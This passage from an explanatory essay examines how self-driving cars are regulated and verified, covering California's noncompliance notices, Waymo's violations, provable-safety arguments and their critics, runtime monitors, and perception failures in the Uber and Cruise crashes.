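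Since 1 July 2026, officers can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. (The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, issues the permits for self-driving cars.)

1. An officer sees an alleged traffic violation. She may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
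2. She leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or sends it to the company.
3. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer marked it for priority review, because she reasonably believed that the driving could injure someone, the limit is 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer has to correct.

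A manufacturer that fails to forward a notice in time can lose its permit. It can also face restrictions or suspension if it doesn't fix the problem or the violations continue, a DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*). Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or weather conditions without withdrawing its permit. The DMV can therefore narrow a car's operational design domain if the manufacturer has set it too broadly.

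A notice may be more useful than a fine to the people who write specifications. It identifies a situation in which a trained observer thought the car had broken the law, but the car's software presumably treated the action as legal. The company still has to find out whether the sensors, the program or the specification was at fault.

The notices can't measure how often cars break the law, because officers see only a small part of the traffic. When a car drives past someone waiting at a crosswalk, there is usually no officer nearby. The DMV does not appear to have published any counts of notices yet, and a count would mean little without the number of miles driven.

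San Francisco has figures for parking, which the notices don't cover. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The daily number nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but Waymo's business in the city was also growing, so the cars may not have become worse at parking.

### Whether few crashes can excuse frequent violations

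In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zones.

Waymo's defenders can argue that traffic rules exist to prevent harm, so a fleet that causes much less harm than human drivers already achieves their purpose. Human drivers break rules constantly, as the recordings of German and Chinese merging traffic show, and regulators don't ban human driving because of it. If injury crashes fall from 1.49 to 0.28 per million miles when Waymo does the driving, a ban on Waymo would also add about 1.2 injury crashes for every million miles that human drivers took over.

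That calculation doesn't work for freeways, because the IIHS study excluded them, and a good record on city streets doesn't show how a car behaves around a road crew at 65 mph. Eleven incursions without an injury, as in the autumn of 2026, are also weak evidence of safety, because the true risk of injury could still be nearly one in four per incursion. Violations help a regulator find a fault before anyone is hurt. With thousands of cars running the same software, the fault will recur until somebody fixes it.

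Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. A fleet might prevent a hundred injuries to people in cars but cause five more among road workers, who never chose to ride in it. Under the British draft, the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The Automated Vehicles Act also requires a car to be capable of driving both safely and legally, so a low crash rate would not be enough by itself in Britain.

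The case against Waymo is weaker for violations that endanger nobody. A car that stops for 20 seconds in a loading bay has broken a rule, but taking it off the road would make no sense if a worse driver replaced it. A regulator has to consider both how dangerous each kind of violation is and how often it happens. Passing a stopped school bus is serious even if it happens rarely, because children step into the road expecting cars to stop for the bus's flashing lights.

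The DMV's order applied only to freeways and let Waymo's cars keep running on city streets, where there is good evidence that they prevent injuries. Such a restriction works when the violations happen in one kind of place. Failures to yield at crosswalks happen on those same city streets, so banning the cars there would also end the reduction in injuries. The DMV would need to know how often the cars yield to people who want to cross, which neither the crash reports nor the notices record.

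## What can be proved about a self-driving car, and under which assumptions

Crash counts show how a fleet has driven so far, but each software update makes them weaker evidence of how it will drive in the future. A mathematical proof can cover situations that no car has encountered, but only if they fit its assumptions, so its value depends on how well those assumptions describe real streets.

### The three parts of a guarantee

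*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. The approach has three parts, which the table describes for the example street.

| Part | What it is | On the example street, when wet |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | The car starts to brake within 0.5 seconds, at 4 m/s² or more. Pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s. The sensors locate everyone whom the van doesn't hide. |
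| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | If someone is on the zebra crossing or wants to cross, and the car can still stop, it stays off the crossing until they have finished. |
| Verifier | A program that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't | The program considers every speed and position that the world model allows, and proves that the car brakes in time. |

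If the verifier succeeds, the car won't break the rule in any situation that fits the first row. On ice the car can't brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the proof doesn't apply.

Nobody can accurately model what each pedestrian will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check them all. Bounds on pedestrian movement work this way. An assumed top speed of 2 metres per second covers a person who strolls, stops or turns back, and nobody has to estimate which is likely.

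For self-driving cars, they propose a ranked rulebook as the specification, plus a smaller set of core rules for situations the world model doesn't cover. The car would keep checking its assumptions and switch to a backup system if any stopped holding. On the example street, the core rules might require only that the car slow down, avoid people and stop at the side.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because tests can miss serious faults. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge far more reliably than anyone can predict what a child at the kerb will do, so the comparison is only partly encouraging for self-driving cars.

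One might object that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include the chance that it is wrong. If a model fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds with a probability of at least

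$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose the assumptions about the zebra crossing fail once in 100,000 passes. A car that passes 20 crossings a day has a 93 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure, but a fleet of 4,000 such cars has only a 45 per cent chance of getting through a single day without one. Most of these failures would harm nobody, because a wrong assumption matters only if someone is in the way. But a company that wants to rely on the proof has to find out how often the assumptions fail, because the proof can't establish that rate.

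### The argument for a provably safe car

Some critics say that proofs are useless for machines that move among people. Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offered self-driving cars as a counterexample. His argument has four premises:

1. Programmers can verify the car's basic software. They have already proved that some small operating-system kernels are free of certain faults, such as buffer overflows and deadlocks, and they can set a hard limit on how long a task takes.
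2. Engineers can measure how often the sensors fail, add backups, and so show that the car will rarely miss a vehicle or a person.
3. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) states formally what a car must do to avoid causing a crash, and comes with a proof.
4. Nobody can verify a large neural network directly, but simple verified code can stand between the network and the controls and block any action that breaks the RSS rules.

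He concludes that the car would have a known limit on its probability of causing a crash.

The premise about basic software is the most secure. Its hard limit on computing time also supports the half-second response time assumed in the safe-distance formula. But a kernel can run on schedule and still execute a program that doesn't account for pedestrians.

The premise about sensors is much weaker. Manheim calls estimating engineering reliability a solved problem, which is roughly true of parts that wear out or break at random. Suppose a camera system and a laser system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is so hard to detect that both systems miss them, perhaps someone lying in the road in heavy rain, the car misses people at least 100 times as often. A backup sensor therefore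 protects better against a broken camera than against conditions that make both systems fail.

### What the critics said, and what changed

Several readers objected to the post, and Manheim changed some of his claims in response. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, first claimed, wrongly, that RSS didn't mention pedestrians. He later accepted that the RSS paper covers them, but called the treatment "extremely cursory" and still objected that the model assumes pedestrians follow its rules, which real ones don't. Manheim replied that the paper treats someone standing in a residential street as likely to move, and keeps cars outside a 50-centimetre radius around her.

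Habryka had a point about that radius, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues get it by assuming that the pedestrian will stop.

Habryka's second objection was to the post's original claim that, if other cars followed the law, cars obeying RSS would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crosswalk, for other illegal acts, and for events such as lightning strikes. He also added that the result could fail with some low probability.

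Guaranteeing only that the car never causes accidents makes the claim much easier to defend, but also less useful. If a child runs out from behind the parked van and the car hits her, the guarantee may still hold. Manheim argues that nobody can demand more, because if a safe system were one whose surroundings contained no harm at all, only a "universal dictator" could be safe. That is a good reply to a demand for no collisions at all, but there are demands in between, such as the EU's requirement to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, whoever causes them. A proof that the car never causes accidents wouldn't show that it meets this requirement.

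Another reader doubted that anyone could define "cause" well enough. If a car skids on ice, for example, no one is responsible for the weather, but the city could have salted the road. RSS avoids the question of cause by stipulating what each road user must do and assigning responsibility to whoever fails to do it. This definition is precise, but a court might still assign responsibility differently.

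Habryka pointed out that ice is also a counterexample to the original claim, since a car with perfect sensors can still overestimate its grip. He added that the car could misread the layout of the road. Manheim said he had included braking problems under ordinary engineering analysis and failure rates, and that the RSS paper deals with obstructions and unmarked roads. The engineering analysis works for worn brake pads, which fail at a rate engineers can measure in advance. Grip, however, changes from one street to the next, so the car has to estimate it while driving. A developer can make a minimum grip an assumption of the proof, as in "if the friction coefficient is at least 0.4, the car stops in time", but the car must then find out whether the assumption is true.

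A misread road layout is even harder to express as a condition. When Waymo's cars drove between the cones of closed freeway lanes, they may have kept a safe distance from every other vehicle. If so, an RSS check would have found nothing wrong unless its input included the lane closure.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made the most general objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A system can learn how often it is wrong about scenes like those in its training data, but it also needs to recognise scenes unlike anything in that data. New ways of getting around keep appearing, and toddlers and deer don't move like adults. He thinks nobody can guarantee that a system will recognise unfamiliar scenes, because its network may represent a new thing as if it were a familiar one.

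Manheim agreed with this in general, but denied that it affected his narrower claim about cars that don't cause accidents. It does affect that claim, because his argument needs the probability that the car fails to identify a person to be low and known. Dietterich's objection is that nobody can know this probability for kinds of people and scenes that aren't in the data. The RSS proof is still valid, but it doesn't establish that a real car won't cause accidents.

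Dietterich and Manheim did agree on a better name. Dietterich suggested "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "leaving aside", and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to his title. The phrase is clumsy, but buyers and regulators can see from it that they should ask for the list of assumptions.

Deliberate attacks are on that list too. Someone could alter a stop sign so that the car's cameras don't recognise it. Manheim notes that people don't blame a human driver when somebody else has removed a sign, and that the attacker would face criminal charges. Both are true, but developers still have reason to protect against the attack, because neither helps a pedestrian the car hits.

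### A monitor with a fallback

The verified code in Manheim's argument is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the car's planned or actual behaviour against the specification while the car drives. In a typical design, the neural network proposes a path several times a second. The monitor accepts the path only if the car could still stop safely after following the next part of it. Otherwise, a simple fallback program takes over and brakes. As in the RSS proof, the car always has a safe stop available because it never gives up one safe option before it has the next.

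The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the fallback, so the company can retrain the network every week without redoing it.

One of Manheim's readers argued that such a monitor would either block so much that the car couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim answered that most of the RSS rules are simple to check. If the car has correctly detected the situation and stays in its lane, the monitor mostly needs to limit the car's speed.

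Whether the monitor allows normal driving near pedestrians depends on the assumptions built into it about them. For someone a metre from the car's path, the assumptions compared earlier lead to speeds ranging from the full limit to little more than walking pace. Engineers could prove a monitor correct under any of these assumptions. Somebody therefore has to resolve the reader's dilemma by deciding what to assume about people who walk towards a kerb, because better mathematics won't settle it.

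Manheim also concedes that the hardest RSS rule to check is the duty to avoid any accident the car can avoid, and says the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally need it. Leaving this rule out matters a lot on a street with pedestrians, because the monitor then wouldn't require the car to steer round someone who had stepped out illegally. The neural network might do so anyway, but nobody would have proved that it does, and a monitor that strictly enforced lane-keeping might block the swerve.

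A monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. If it checks the car ten times a second and rejects one safe action in 100,000, it brakes needlessly about once every three hours. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is about 14,400 needless interventions a day, any of which could injure a passenger or surprise the driver behind. Developers will be tempted to loosen the monitor until it stops annoying people, and they should check after each change whether the proof still holds.

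A monitor can also classify dangerous driving as safe if its assumptions are wrong. In the simulator test of car-following described earlier, the dry-road limits allowed dangerous driving on snow.

### Evidence that a monitor can check

A monitor needs data on where people are. If it relies on the main system's perception, it shares that system's mistakes. If it has its own perception, it must distinguish a running pedestrian from a plastic bag in the wind, which makes it nearly as complicated as the system it is supposed to check.

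*Certified Control*, a design from MIT, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main system must send the monitor a certificate containing evidence that the proposed action is safe. In MIT's example, a car can drive straight ahead only if the main system supplies laser scans showing that nothing is in the way. The sensor signs each scan cryptographically, so the main system can't fake one. If the evidence is insufficient, the monitor brings the car to a safe stop. MIT researchers have demonstrated this in simulation and on a small racecar, both much simpler settings than a busy street.

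The monitor in this example checks only whether the lane is empty, so it would stop for a wheelchair user, a deer or a fallen ladder as it would for someone on foot. The rule against hitting things therefore doesn't depend on recognizing pedestrians, which is one of the main sources of error.

It helps less with other rules. A scan of an empty lane doesn't show that a person on the pavement will stay there, so the monitor still needs a bound on her movement. It helps least with yielding. Someone waiting beside a zebra crossing isn't in the car's way, so to give her priority the car must recognise that she is a person and wants to cross, which no simple check on laser points can establish.

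### Rules in training and searches for violations

Developers can also use the rules while training the network, so that it proposes fewer bad actions. The simplest way is to subtract points whenever the network breaks a rule in simulation. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, used formal verification instead. They asked a language model to write plans for robots as short computer programs. Their software converted each program into a diagram of states and transitions. A model checker, which examines every possible path through the diagram, then tested it against rules written in temporal logic. They trained the language model on the plans that passed. Afterwards, it was 30 per cent more likely to write a plan that met the rules.

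No person had to label the examples, so the method could be repeated with little human work. But the plans were for robot tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for a network that steers a car in traffic. The training also makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, so each new plan still needs to be checked before the robot carries it out.

The paper also proves that a sequence of safe plans is safe, provided that the car breaks no rule when it switches from one plan to the next. For example, "stop at the crossing" and "pull away" can each be a safe plan, but the sequence is unsafe if the car pulls away while someone is still crossing.

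Testers can also search a finished system for violations. In 2021 the tool AVChecker checked two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. It translated the relevant program code and 28 driving rules into logic, then used a solver to look for situations in which the code would break a rule. It found 19 violations. Both systems have changed since, but the results showed that rules about crossings and junctions could be missing from software that many developers had read.

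AVChecker depended on code that people had written as explicit conditions, such as "if the light is red, stop". A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, with no such conditions written out. Testers of learned drivers therefore mostly search for failures in simulation, as *ScenePilot* does when it looks for situations that a car could survive but its software can't handle. Finding a violation proves that the system has a fault, but a search can miss the situations that would reveal one.

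### When a camera decides who is a pedestrian

Suppose that none of these difficulties arose, and engineers had a perfect proof that the car's planning software always yields to pedestrians. The software can't refer to pedestrians directly. It has only a predicate, "pedestrian detected", which a neural network sets to true or false after processing the camera images. So the engineers have proved

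$$\mathbf{G}(\text{detected} \rightarrow \text{yields})$$

while the law and the public want

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \text{yields})$$

If the network fails to detect someone on the zebra crossing, the predicate "detected" is false. An "if A, then B" statement counts as true whenever A is false, so the car satisfies a formula that begins "if a pedestrian is detected" even if it hits that person. A monitor that uses the same predicate would report no violation.

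To get from the first formula to the second, the engineers would need to prove

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \text{detected})$$

To prove that a self-driving car recognizes pedestrians correctly, developers would need a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in camera images, including one in a carnival costume, carrying a mattress or half hidden by an umbrella. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers use neural networks to recognize pedestrians.

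The robot plans of Yang, Ward and colleagues have the same gap. Their model checker covers every combination of true and false values that the robot's sensing functions could return, but it doesn't check whether a "false" value is correct.

This gap has already contributed to a death. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. According to documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarised in Schneier on Security's *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident* (2019), the car could not recognise all pedestrians and its safety operator was probably watching a video. The car's sensors detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, ample time to stop. But the software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the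 classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.

The designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so even a correct proof that the Uber car always yielded to pedestrians on crosswalks would not have helped her.

A fallback can fail for the same reason. Pulling over after a crash is sensible in most cases, but when the Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, it stopped and then pulled over with the woman underneath. Engineers who later reviewed the crash found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) notes that a human driver would probably have stayed where they were. A specification could forbid the car to move with a person beneath it, but the car would need a way to detect that, and most of its sensors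 point outwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole car, even if nobody can write one for the camera network. "The car does not hit anybody" refers to the positions of bodies and bumpers, which engineers can define exactly. The world model then includes the camera network's errors, and the verifier has to show that the car stays safe despite them.

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explains in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that his group proves a system is safe as long as the errors in a neural network's output stay within certain bounds. The group then estimates statistically how often the errors stay within those bounds. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada has been testing the method on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier.

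On the example street, engineers might prove that the car stops in time if its estimate of each pedestrian's position is accurate to within half a metre. To be 95 per cent confident that the network's error exceeds half a metre in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, they would then need to test it on about 300,000 independent real encounters and find no failures. Several thousand frames of the same person walking past would count as one encounter.

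Pedestrians are harder to detect than aircraft carriers in one respect, because the car doesn't know in advance whether anyone is on the crossing. The drone's operators know that there is a ship ahead, so the network only has to work out where the ship is. A missed pedestrian is absent from the data altogether, which is different from a position error of 50 or 80 centimetres. The test therefore has to count missed people separately, and somebody has to go through the recordings to find them.

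The 300,000 encounters also have to resemble the ones the car will have next year. Dietterich recommended that companies maintain safety after the car is on the road by recording near misses, finding out what caused them and changing the design. He thought budget cuts and staff turnover in the team responsible were often a greater threat to this work than any technical problem.
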